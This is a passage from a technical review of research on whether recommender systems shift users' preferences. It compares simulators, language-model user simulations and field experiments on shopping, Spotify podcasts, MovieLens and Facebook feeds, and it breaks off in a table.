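Their metric adds three scores for a user's picks. The two described earlier rate the picks by her preferences at the time and by those she would have had with the random recommender, and the third rates them by her starting preferences. The myopic recommender totalled 9.69 and the non-myopic one, trained by reinforcement learning, totalled 6.33, which is 35% worse. That percentage doesn't measure extra drift, and a different weighting of the scores would have changed it. The non-myopic recommender did better than the myopic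 one on current preferences and worse on the other two scores.

The test used simulated users in place of real ones, because researchers can't check the network's estimates against real users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues gave the simulated users an update rule adapted from economics, in which people move toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true update rule, and it predicted users' average drift under the random recommender.

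The learned model did much worse at estimating how much drift the non-myopic recommender induced. The gap between the recommender's score under users' current preferences and its score under the preferences they would have had with a random recommender was 8.6, but the model estimated 3.5. For a recommender trained to avoid shifting users' preferences, the gap was 0.7 and the model estimated 1.5. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the difference between them, at 2.0 instead of 7.9. A likely reason is that the non-myopic recommender led users into situations that were rare in the training data.

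These results all relied on the correct choice model, which nobody has for real people. Carroll and colleagues also tried a wrong one and still got fairly good estimates. They suggest detecting a wrong choice model by its poorer predictions of what users pick. That would work in some cases, but not in the example above, where the share-based and topic-first models predict the same clicks unless something varies the feed independently of the user's preferences.

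### Four years of real listening

Researchers can at least test whether a simulator fitted to real logs predicts what the same people did later. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, who also built the mosaic of choice models described earlier, tested this in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025) using the music listening logs of 1,262 people aged 12 to 25. They trained a recommender on six months of records, fitted a choice model to the next six months, and compared the simulation with real listening over the following four years.

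In Ungruh and colleagues' choice model, a simulated listener favours genres she has heard often or recently. Each past listen has a weight of $t^{-d}$, where $t$ is the number of hours since it happened. A listen from 100 hours ago has a weight of 0.25 if $d = 0.3$ and 0.025 if $d = 0.8$. The researchers tried six values of $d$ and gave each person the one that best reproduced the genres of the new artists she discovered. The value of $d$ made little difference on average. With one recommender, the genre match ranged from 0.594 to 0.610 across the six values, where 1 is a perfect match.

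The match then declined for listeners of all ages, mostly in the first two years. For those who were 13 at the start, it fell from 0.684 in the first month to 0.578 a year later and 0.497 by the age of 17. The simulation overestimated their continuing interest in alternative music:

| 13-year-olds at the start | First four weeks | One year later | At age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative artists, real | 17.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
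| Alternative artists, simulated | 21.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| New artists in four weeks, real | 13.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| New artists in four weeks, simulated | 18.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |

This age group had only 42 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline also appeared in the much larger groups of older listeners.

Simulated listeners' tastes moved about as far as real listeners' tastes, but to different places. Ungruh and colleagues measured how similar people's new artists were to the music they had listened to before the simulation began. The average similarity was 0.632 for real listeners, and 0.646 or 0.617 for simulated ones, depending on the recommender. Among real listeners, younger people also moved further than older people, but age had no overall effect in the simulation. A researcher who had calibrated only the average amount of change could have missed both differences.

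The study doesn't show how much of the real change was induced drift. Its simulated listeners chose only from ten recommendations a week, whereas real teenagers also hear music from friends. The comparison used records of what people played, not what any service had shown them. It also counted only the first time someone listened to an artist, so returns to old favourites would not appear in the results. The study is still strong evidence against assuming that a model that fits six months of listening will fit years later.

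### Simulators checked against live tests

An A/B test, a field experiment comparing two versions of a service, is a more direct check on whether a simulator responds correctly to a change of recommender. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) made this check on YouTube Music, which asks new users to choose artists they like. They fitted simulated users to logs from the existing method of choosing which artists to show. They then simulated a new method that favoured artists the user was likely to pick, and compared the forecast with a live experiment and with what happened after the launch.

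| Change from the old method (95% interval) | Artists picked | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|
| Live experiment, about 134,000 people | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation, 200,000 simulated users | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch, 500,000 people | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The forecasts were very close to the results after launch, but this was not a demanding test because the new method changed so little. A forecast of no change in artists picked would also have fallen inside the interval for the real result. The launch figures also come from a before-and-after comparison, which assumes that nothing else changed people's behaviour in the meantime.

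Hsu and colleagues also compared three settings of another method. The simulation ranked them in the same order as a large live experiment did for artists picked, but not for artists shown. They say their approach should work when the training data are varied and the new policy isn't radically different from the old ones. A simulation of severe drift would usually fail the second condition.

The simulation matched engagement during a sign-up process. Each simulated user's musical tastes were fixed before the process began, so the model included no preference drift. Hsu and colleagues inferred those tastes from what real users listened to in their first weeks on the service. These data were confounded because listening depended partly on recommendations based on the artists users had picked at sign-up. They expect this effect to shrink over a longer period, as people search for music themselves.

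*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight simulators that used language models to play shoppers against an A/B test of two ranking methods on a large Asian shopping platform. Each simulator ran each method on 5,000 simulated users, and the paper compared the simulated change in click-through rate with the real one. The simulated changes ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real change. The paper's own simulator came closest, at 0.713 times.

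The results also show that simulators can predict individual choices about equally well but differ widely in how well they reproduce an A/B test's effect. In a separate test on recorded sessions, their simulator predicted a shopper's exact next action 32.0% of the time, and a rival, Customer-R1, did so 31.1% of the time. But Customer-R1 reproduced only 19% of the A/B test's effect, compared with 71% for their simulator. With just one A/B test, it's hard to know whether the same simulator would come closest again, but the difference is large enough that next-action accuracy looks like a poor substitute for testing a change of recommender. Researchers still use similar substitutes. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) presents a simulated user designed for A/B testing, but checks its realism against held-out film and fashion records instead of a live test.

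Zhao and colleagues also matched engagement, not drift, since they compared clicks while the two groups were still seeing different rankings.

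## Do users simulated by language models behave like real ones?

Zhao and colleagues' comparison used language models to simulate shoppers. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and researchers increasingly use them in place of hand-written choice models, mainly because they respond to content. Jiang and colleagues' model would represent a film only as a number, whereas a language model can process the film's description, even if no user in the logs has watched it. A drift simulation also needs its users to change over time as people do, which is much harder to check.

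### From a profile to a click

*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. Each prompt contains a "memory" $M$ and a list $L$. The memory describes the user and her history, for example that she is between 35 and 44, works in customer service and gave the film *Crimson Tide* four out of five. The list contains the items on the page, labelled A, B, C and so on, and the language model answers with a letter. The choice model is the probability $P(a_i \mid M, L)$ that the language model gives to each letter $a_i$.

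Most public datasets don't record the list of items that the real user saw. For these datasets, Wei and colleagues mix the item the user chose with between 2 and 12 others. Some of these are picked at random, some were chosen by similar users, and some resemble the user's past choices. The simulated user therefore chooses from a list that the real user may never have seen, and its score depends partly on how tempting the added items are.

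### A simulated restaurant guide

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static Testbeds*, built a more elaborate system called RecInter. Its main experiment simulates 1,000 users of a restaurant guide over ten rounds, using real ratings and reviews from the Google Local dataset. The experiment includes only Californian restaurants and people with more than 300 recorded interactions, so the simulated users represent unusually active reviewers.

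Each profile combines statistics from the person's history, such as her favourite categories and average rating, with two descriptions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The first covers her tastes, budget and habits. In the second, GPT-4o guesses details such as her age range and income from her reviews.

Her memory stores the lists she saw, what she did and the reasoning that the model produced before she did it. Before each decision, the program ranks these memories by

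$$0.7\,e^{-0.2t} + 0.3\,s,$$

where $t$ is the time since the event and $s$ is its similarity to the current recommendations. The highest-ranked memories go into the prompt. She can then like, dislike, share or buy something, write a review, react to someone else's review, or do nothing. Her action immediately updates the restaurant's sales and reviews, which other users then see. Language models also play the merchants, who can reply to reviews.

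To train the simulated users, Jin and colleagues first ran the system with GPT-4o and kept 5,295 examples that passed a series of filters. One filter checked that the places a simulated user liked were in the real person's history and that the places she disliked were not. The team then used these examples to further train, or fine-tune, a much smaller model.

In one test of how closely simulated users match real ones, each simulated user saw 20 items, half of them from the history of the real person it simulated, and picked the ones that matched its interests. On the restaurant data, the simulated users were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 69% for GPT-4o without the extra training. The test counts everything in a person's history as a correct pick, even a restaurant the person regretted visiting.

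In a harder version of the test, only two of the 20 items were real choices. The reported accuracy was 62%, although a user who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of roughly 92%, so the three figures can't all be right under their usual definitions.

Jin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare samples of simulated behaviour from RecInter and three earlier systems. RecInter had the highest win rate, at 69% with each tie counted as half a win. GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority view of three graduate students in 26 of 30 cases. However, GPT-4o had generated RecInter's training examples, so it may have favoured behaviour like its own.

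Across the whole population, the simulated mix of likes, dislikes and reviews roughly matched the real data, and five of the six most popular restaurants were the same. The simulated reviews were more positive than real ones. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that makes language models cautious and friendly.

### Too active, too alike and too easily pleased

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, also found that simulated users were more positive than real ones. They collected three months of logs from 200 users of the video platform Kuaishou, covering videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches. Each language model received a person's profile and history and predicted that person's response to a new item or situation. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, and most models scored no more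 than 40% on yes-or-no actions such as liking and sharing. Giving the models a longer history didn't reliably help, though newer models may do better.

The errors also ran in consistent directions. The simulated users acted too often, resembled one another too closely and were too polite. Each of these biases could distort a simulation of preference drift. If users seldom reject anything, the recommender receives little feedback showing that it has misjudged them. Researchers also can't learn much about whether a recommender makes people more alike when the simulated users start out too similar.

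Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured a similar problem across 24 simulators, but in conversations with AI assistants rather than in feeds. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model extracted each person's goal, and each simulator pursued that goal in a new conversation. A language model then described how each user behaved, such as how they phrased requests and responded to answers, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

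If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in group $c$, and $M(c)$ is the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar coding goals had a divergence of 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users. The gaps were larger for writing. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations, all the simulators looked close to real users because the conversations shared subjects and vocabulary. These figures don't measure how far a simulated viewer's clicks would be from a real viewer's, but they show that simulated users can produce text similar to real users' while behaving differently.

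### When an instruction to browse changes what users like

A language model can also misinterpret the profile of the user it simulates. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, that give each user an activity level as well as tastes. The activity level is supposed to determine only how long the user browses. Kim and colleagues raised the activity level of low-activity users without changing their tastes.

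Each simulated user could browse 20 films or CDs, four to a page, with the best matches first. In the film test with Agent4Rec, raising the activity setting increased the average number of pages viewed from 1.0 to 3.1 and the average satisfaction score from 3.18 to 7.44. More active users also picked items that suited their profiles less well, even when compared with less active users on the same page. Raising the conformity or variety setting had little effect on satisfaction.

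Kim and colleagues then made the recommendations worse, so that only one film in ten was a good match. The active users still gave an average satisfaction score of 6.51, about twice what the inactive users had given when half the films were good matches. A company that compared two recommenders this way could easily pick the worse one if the users simulated for it were more active.

Among real users, the more active ones gave lower average ratings, with a correlation of −0.37 for films but only −0.07 for CDs. Browsing more may not be what makes them stricter, since keen film-watchers may run out of films they love. But the correlations don't support simulators in which browsing more makes people easier to please.

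In a drift simulation, this error would compound. The active user's poorly matched picks would enter her history, the recommender would retrain on them, and her tastes would appear to broaden only because of an instruction to keep browsing.

Kim and colleagues' remedy compares how often the user's favourite categories appear on each page with how often they appeared in her real history. The prompt labels the page as above, around or below her usual standard, and the simulated user leaves after two poor pages in a row. This reduced the leak. It also ties the simulated user to her past tastes, which is sensible when simulating one evening's browsing but could suppress genuine change over a simulated year.

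### What real data can correct

Supporters of these simulators can reasonably argue that such faults are fixable. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 1,024 examples of real choices, which clearly improved its predictions of choices it hadn't seen, although larger models without this training still did better on news articles. In Mehri and colleagues' coding test, a small model trained to simulate people had a divergence of 0.247, almost the same as that of the best general-purpose model. Combining two simulators with different strengths also brought the simulated population closer to the real one than either did alone.

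Some evidence also comes from a live platform. Zhao and colleagues' simulator reproduced 71% of the effect of a real change in ranking. Language-model users may therefore become good models of how people choose. Correcting how their preferences change over time is harder, because the logs needed for training mix changes in real users' preferences with changes in what the feed showed them.

### Does the simulated person change?

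*MEMOIR* (2026), which presents a recommender designed to follow changing interests, reports that real users' histories changed substantially, even among the quarter of users who drifted least. Those histories record consumption, so some of the change may come from what the users were shown. Yet most language-model simulators give each user a static profile, as Wanyan, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems*. Their own system updates the profile as the user interacts, and its behaviour matched that of real users more closely.

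The memories of RecInter's simulated users grow, but Jin and colleagues describe no step that rewrites their profiles. One simulated user had a strong preference for seafood and Italian food, but bought from McDonald's because its reviews and sales were so good. Her profile still described the same tastes afterwards. Her memory of the meal could still affect what she later picked from a fixed menu, which would count as preference drift. The size of that effect would depend on the retrieval formula and the language model, and Jin and colleagues did not check either against how real diners change.

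In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let simulated shoppers' profiles change. They ran up to 20,000 shoppers through 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Every few rounds, they prompted the language model to review each shopper's history and rewrite her current profile, while keeping the original as an anchor.

This works like the earlier update rule with a pull back toward the user's starting taste, except that the strength of the pull depends on how the language model responds to the prompt's wording instead of being set by researchers. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that researchers can't easily determine how sensitive a simulated user's behaviour is to the prompt or the choice of model. Yang and colleagues' shoppers must also pick one item every round,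 so they can't respond to a bad list by buying nothing.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the categories users engaged with changed from one day to the next, using 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two days' categories. The average was 0.63 for real Kuaishou users and 0.17 for synthetic ones. But the synthetic users came from LoCoMo, an artificial dataset about long-term memory, and were not responding to a feed.

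The measure captures variety as well as drift. Suppose someone watches football, cookery and news on Monday, then football, travel and music on Tuesday. The two days share one category out of five, which gives a score of 0.8, even if the viewer has liked all five for years. Comparing synthetic and real histories this way gives good reason to doubt that they look alike, but it doesn't measure how fast preferences change.

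### Why a good match can miss the drift

Predicting single choices is a poor test of whether a simulation reproduces drift, because each step of drift can be tiny. With the earlier update rule and $r = 0.01$, a user's weight on topic A rises from 0.600 to 0.604 in one round. A simulated user whose weight never changes would predict her next choice almost as well as one whose weight changes with hers. Distinguishing 60.0% from 60.4% with any confidence would take nearly 60,000 choices. After 100 rounds, however, the real user's weight would be 0.85, while the unchanging simulated user's would still be 0.60.

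Prediction tests also usually give the language model the person's real history up to the choice it has to predict, so the prompt already contains evidence of any change in taste. In a drift simulation, the model has to generate that history itself, one pick at a time, and any error in an early pick affects both the later prompts and the recommender's training.

Reproducing a familiar pattern is weak evidence that simulated users' preferences change realistically. Jin and colleagues gave one restaurant chain, Panda Express, three good reviews and 100 sales before the simulation began, and it went on to collect more likes. They present this as the Matthew effect, in which popular things become more popular. But users with fixed tastes would produce the same effect if they treated high sales as a sign of quality.

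They also found that McDonald's received 15.2% of all interactions, and that renaming it "Stack Shack" cut its likes substantially. They call this brand loyalty, but a share of all interactions can't show whether the same people came back. The drop after renaming may instead reflect how often the language model's training text mentions McDonald's. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) raise the related problem that language models have trained on scientific literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from a simulation may be reproduced from published research.

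An earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), examined 35 simulations in which language-model users interact, mostly in social settings and not with recommenders. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable or resembled a known social pattern. Another seven used objective checks only as supporting evidence. Larooij and Törnberg argue for a stricter standard, operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. They criticise judging social media simulations by whether the posts read like human ones when the purpose is to test how an algorithm affects the way people interact.

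To meet that standard, a drift simulation would have to match the result of the experiment described earlier, in which two groups of real people use different recommenders and then choose from the same menu. The simulated users would start from those people's earlier histories, spend the same period with each recommender, and choose from the same menu. If the real groups' choices differed by five percentage points and the simulated groups' choices didn't differ, the simulation would have missed the induced drift, even if it had predicted individual clicks well.

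## Do real tastes change with what is recommended in comics, music, films and shops?

Every simulation with an update rule assumes that what people see or consume affects how much they like similar things afterwards. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested part of this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* by showing two groups of people the same comics in different orders.

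### The same fifty comics in two orders

The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Leqi and colleagues gave them ten strips from each of five comic series: one about a family, one about an office, one of gags, and two of political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal. One group of 40 people cycled through the series, reading one strip from each in turn. Another group of 38 read all ten strips from one series before moving on to the next. Everyone rated each strip from 1 to 9 right after reading it, and the session took less than half an hour.

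Readers with the mixed order gave higher average ratings to all five series. If people's liking for each series had stayed fixed, the averages should have been about the same in both groups. The difference was 0.57 points for the liberal cartoons, 0.45 for the conservative ones, 0.29 for the family series, 0.13 for the gags and 0.05 for the office series. Leqi and colleagues counted the first three differences as statistically significant.

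The design tests whether people's responses to a series depend on what they read between its strips, which simple update rules ignore. Both groups read each series' strips in the same sequence, so a reader who reached the tenth liberal cartoon had always seen the same nine liberal cartoons before it. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in an item depends only on how often she has seen it and how she responded. That rule predicts no average difference between the two orders. If the difference is real, the rule is missing something that affects people within minutes.

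However, the evidence is weaker than the reported figures suggest. The 95% interval for the liberal cartoons runs from 0.30 to 0.84, but it was calculated by resampling single ratings, which treats ten ratings from one reader as ten independent opinions. The paper describes a significance test that reshuffles whole readers, yet its p-values are almost exactly those implied by the narrow intervals. Readers also varied a lot in how generous they were, and the spread of their total scores suggests that chance alone could easily give two groups of this size averages a quarter of a point apart. The 0.57 is therefore suggestive, and the 0.29 could be luck.

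Even a real difference wouldn't show which way exposure pushes people's tastes. Ten political cartoons in a row may have bored the readers, or the variety may have made each series more enjoyable. Daily comic readers rated all five series 0.39 to 0.69 points higher in the block order, while less frequent readers rated all five 0.55 to 1.48 points higher in the mixed order. The two kinds of reader may respond in opposite ways, but each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people, so a few generous raters could also have produced this pattern.

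The study can't show a lasting change either, because nobody came back later to choose from the same comics. A reader who tires of political cartoons one afternoon may want them just as much the next morning. Leqi and colleagues chose comics partly because they expected most people to have no strong tastes in them. They suggest that recommendations may affect preferences much less in music, where people already have strong tastes.

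### One person's variety and everyone's

The field experiments on shopping and podcasts also measure how concentrated total demand is, which is different from how much people's choices overlap. If four users all consumed the same four items, their choices would overlap completely even though demand was spread evenly across the items.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender gets all four to consume both A and B instead, each person's variety doubles, but the group's demand becomes concentrated on two items rather than four. In the same way, a shop's bestsellers can take a growing share of sales while each customer's basket becomes more varied.

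### A prediction tested in a shop

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) predicted this combination, using a mathematical model and a simulation of shoppers choosing with the help of working recommenders. Many recommenders rely on past sales, so they have little basis for suggesting a product that hardly anyone has bought. In the simulation, such recommenders could lead each person to new products but often led everyone to the same ones, so individual variety could rise while sales as a whole became more concentrated.

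Hosanagar later tested the idea on real customers. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment in August 2013 with 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. About 77% of them saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel of either products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item, or products also bought by people who had bought it.

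Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product category sells equally and close to 1 when a few categories make almost all the sales. Both recommenders made the shop's sales more concentrated. The "also bought" panel had the larger effect, raising the five most popular subcategories' share of purchases from 10.0% to 14.5%. Within departments, it raised the Gini coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pets and from 0.71 to 0.81 for toys. The coefficient rose in 15 of the 16 departments, but only seven of the increases were statistically significant.

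Less popular products also sold more, but their sales rose by less than those of popular products, so their share of total sales fell.

The results for individual shoppers were much less clear. Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change in the variety of what each person bought, although variety did increase for films. Across the shop, more pairs of subcategories had at least one buyer in common. But of the million visitors, only 3,923 saw recommendations and bought anything, and most of these buyers bought a single item, so their purchases couldn't become less varied.

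The simulation had therefore predicted the direction of the change in total sales four years before the experiment ran. For individuals, the simulation predicted only that variety could rise, which was much harder to get wrong. The match is good evidence for the simulation's account of how recommenders distribute sales, but the experiment measured only what people viewed and bought, not what they preferred.

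The experiment also gave the feedback loop little chance to develop. The recommenders retrained every three days, but on data from the whole website, where most visitors saw no recommendations. The loop would probably have been stronger if everyone had seen them. The data ended with the experiment, so they can't show whether shopping returned to normal once the panels disappeared.

### Podcasts for people who had never tried one

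Holtz and colleagues' own experiment did follow people afterwards. It ran for two weeks from 18 April 2019 and included 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. All saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age range and country.

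Personalisation increased the average number of podcasts streamed per user by 29%, from about 0.077 to 0.099. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, not from heavier listening by those who would have tried one anyway. Among people who streamed at least one, the variety of categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Listeners in that group were also 6.0% more different from one another on the measure Holtz and colleagues used. These results partly overlap, since someone who sticks to one category is further from the average mix than someone who samples several.

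Demand was also less concentrated. The Gini coefficient across the thousand most popular podcasts fell from 0.69 to 0.64 with personalisation, whereas recommendations had raised it in the shop.

The fall in individual variety may partly reflect how podcasts are labelled. Holtz and colleagues scored each listener's variety as

$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of her streams in category $c$. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides her streams equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. But a podcast can have several category labels, and each stream is then divided equally among them. One episode of *World's Best Parents*, which has four labels, gives a listener a score of 1.39. Ten different podcasts labelled only as comedy give her a score of 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from people in the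 personalised group choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

The comparison also involves different groups of listeners, because personalisation raised the number of users who tried a podcast by 36%. These extra listeners may have had narrower interests from the start. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either version, and still found a fall in variety. However, they had to infer who those people were from only age, gender and account age.

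### After the shelf disappeared

During the experiment, the personalised group also streamed 10% more podcasts from parts of the app where the recommendations hadn't changed, such as search, and those streams were 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that personalised recommendations might affect people's preferences. They also cite an experiment on a news site in which personalisation narrowed what people read even in unpersonalised sections.

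The podcast result has a simpler explanation. A listener who discovers a podcast on the home page may go to her library or the search box for the next episode. Her streams outside the home page would then change because she has found a programme she likes, even if her tastes are the same as before.

The results after the experiment fit this explanation better than a lasting change in taste. Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until 17 July, about eleven weeks after the experiment ended. The differences between the groups in how much people listened, how varied their listening was and how much they differed from one another quickly shrank, and some disappeared. The same was true of listening that began outside the home page.

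This comes fairly close to the fixed-menu test of preference. Spotify removed the shelf when the experiment ended, then in late May gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position. The app showed podcasts to the two groups about equally often throughout the follow-up. If the earlier recommendations had changed people's preferences, the groups should have kept choosing differently from these similar menus. Some of the convergence after late May could have come from the other group catching up once it also had personalised recommendations, but that can't explain any earlier convergence.

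The result is evidence against a large, lasting effect from a small dose of recommendations. The ten podcasts on the shelf stayed the same for the two weeks, and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast. Using a personalised feed every day for five years is a very different experience, and Holtz and colleagues say their experiment can't measure the effect of long-term exposure.

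### What a recommended film tells the viewer

A recommendation can change someone's choices by giving them information. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on the film-rating site MovieLens (*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, 2024). The registered plan (Aridor, *The Value of Recommender Systems*, 2021) was to run the experiment from March to October 2021, randomise which films the site recommended, and compare the recommended films with control films chosen so that differences in personal taste would not affect the comparison.

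A recommendation might lead someone to consider a film she would otherwise have overlooked, or it might inform her that the film would suit her. Aridor and colleagues separated these two effects in the experiment and found that the information mattered more. Recommendations changed what people believed about films, and those beliefs affected what they watched, especially among less experienced users.

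This supports the main idea of *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, the earlier simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in which users' choices change because they learn about films, not because their tastes change.

A site might persuade a viewer to try a Korean thriller by predicting that she would give it four and a half stars. An update rule that then raises her interest in thrillers doesn't distinguish learning about a film from a change in taste, but the two should have different effects once the recommendations stop. Information about one film could affect her choices until she watches it, but it needn't affect her interest in other thrillers. If her taste had changed, she would also choose more thrillers that the site had never recommended.

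The MovieLens experiment was not designed to detect that wider change, because it compared films rather than groups of people. If the recommendations had made the viewer fonder of thrillers in general, she would have watched more of both the recommended and the control thrillers, and comparing the two would not have revealed the change. To find out whether her viewing later returned to normal, researchers would need a second group who had received different recommendations.

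### Newer simulations beside the field results

More recent simulations predict the same measures of diversity. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two years of shopping with several recommenders. They varied how often the simulated customers picked from the recommended list, from never to always.

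After the two years, customers who always followed recommendations had spread their purchases more evenly than those who never did. Their average individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, total sales were up to 28% more concentrated. Barlacchi and colleagues say that these results confirm Lee and Hosanagar's experiment.

The two studies agree about total sales. The claim about individuals is too strong, because Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change, and the two studies measure an individual's variety in almost opposite ways. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each shopper's Gini coefficient over every category in the shop, including those she bought nothing from, so a shopper who buys one item gets nearly the least varied score possible. Barlacchi and colleagues included only the categories the customer had bought from, so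 someone who buys only coffee gets a coefficient of 0, which counts as perfectly diverse.

Barlacchi and colleagues measure how evenly a customer divides her purchases among the things she buys, not how many different things she buys. They report that the apparent gain in individual diversity came mainly from repeated purchases of a few items that were already popular.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by largely the same team, added simulated music listening based on the histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a service that records what people play. Recommendations affected the whole population much less in music than in shopping. With one recommender, going from no use to full use raised the concentration of total Amazon sales, measured by the Gini coefficient, from 0.71 to 0.95 and more than doubled the overlap between customers. On Last.fm, concentration changed little with any recommender,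 and overlap rose by at most 15%. The paper attributes the smaller rise in overlap to the much larger number of items in the music data, which leaves listeners with less in common to begin with.

| | Compared with | One person's variety | Concentration of demand | Similarity between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shopping (Barlacchi and colleagues) | No recommendations | More even | Higher with most recommenders | Higher or lower, depending on the recommender |
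| Real shopping (Lee and Hosanagar) | No recommendations | No consistent change | Higher | Not measured directly |
| Simulated music (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*) | No recommendations | More even | Little change | Little change |
| Real podcasts (Holtz and colleagues) | Popular podcasts | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Results from simulated and real shops match on concentration, but the music simulation and the podcast experiment gave different results on individual variety. This difference doesn't refute the simulation, because the two studies used different baselines and measures. Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, which sends many people to the same few programmes, so almost any personalised list would make listeners less alike. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, recommending the most popular items also made users more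 alike than any personalised method did.

A fairer test of the music simulation would switch from a list of popular items to a personalised one, as Spotify did. It would also need simulated users who were new to the medium, because nobody in Spotify's experiment had ever streamed a podcast on the service, whereas the Last.fm listeners had months of history.

Observational evidence from Spotify doesn't settle whether recommendations change tastes. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from algorithmic recommendations. The recommendations may have been narrowing their listening, but it's also possible that people who want more variety look for it themselves.

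### Two simulated years and two real weeks

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, individual consumption became less varied as the simulation went on, even when users never followed recommendations. The decline by itself is therefore not evidence of induced drift. Some of it may come from histories getting longer. Most items in a short history appear only once, which makes consumption look even, and favourites stand out as the history grows.

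The field experiments were too short to test a trend this long. The shop and podcast experiments each lasted two weeks, about 2% of the simulated period. Barlacchi and colleagues say their framework still needs validation against long-term observational or experimental data.

It is easier to check whether these simulations make the effects of recommendations last too long. When a simulated user ignores the recommender, many of her options are things she has already consumed often. If she accepts a recommended artist several times, that artist can become one of her regular options, and she may keep choosing it after the recommendations stop. Researchers could switch off the simulated recommender after two weeks and follow the users for another eleven. If the differences between users with different recommenders persisted, the effects would last longer in the simulation than they did on Spotify.

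## What happened when the ranking of large social media feeds was changed?

The field experiments on shopping and podcasts recorded what people bought and played. On social media, researchers have mostly used surveys to test whether changing the feed affects people's political attitudes.

### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, a team of academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Each change lasted three months, and the team compared these users with others who kept their usual feed.

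In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm on both platforms with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a different change on 23,377 Facebook users. A Facebook program scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. The new ranking moved down every post from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, whether or not the post was about politics. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%, or from 143 a day to 92. The other side's share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from sources on neither side.

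A third experiment removed posts that users had reshared from other accounts. The research team's summary, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), gives figures for this experiment and the chronological feed.

| Change to the Facebook feed | Political content | Untrustworthy sources | Use of Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
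| Chronological order | Up 15% | Up 69% | About a fifth less time |
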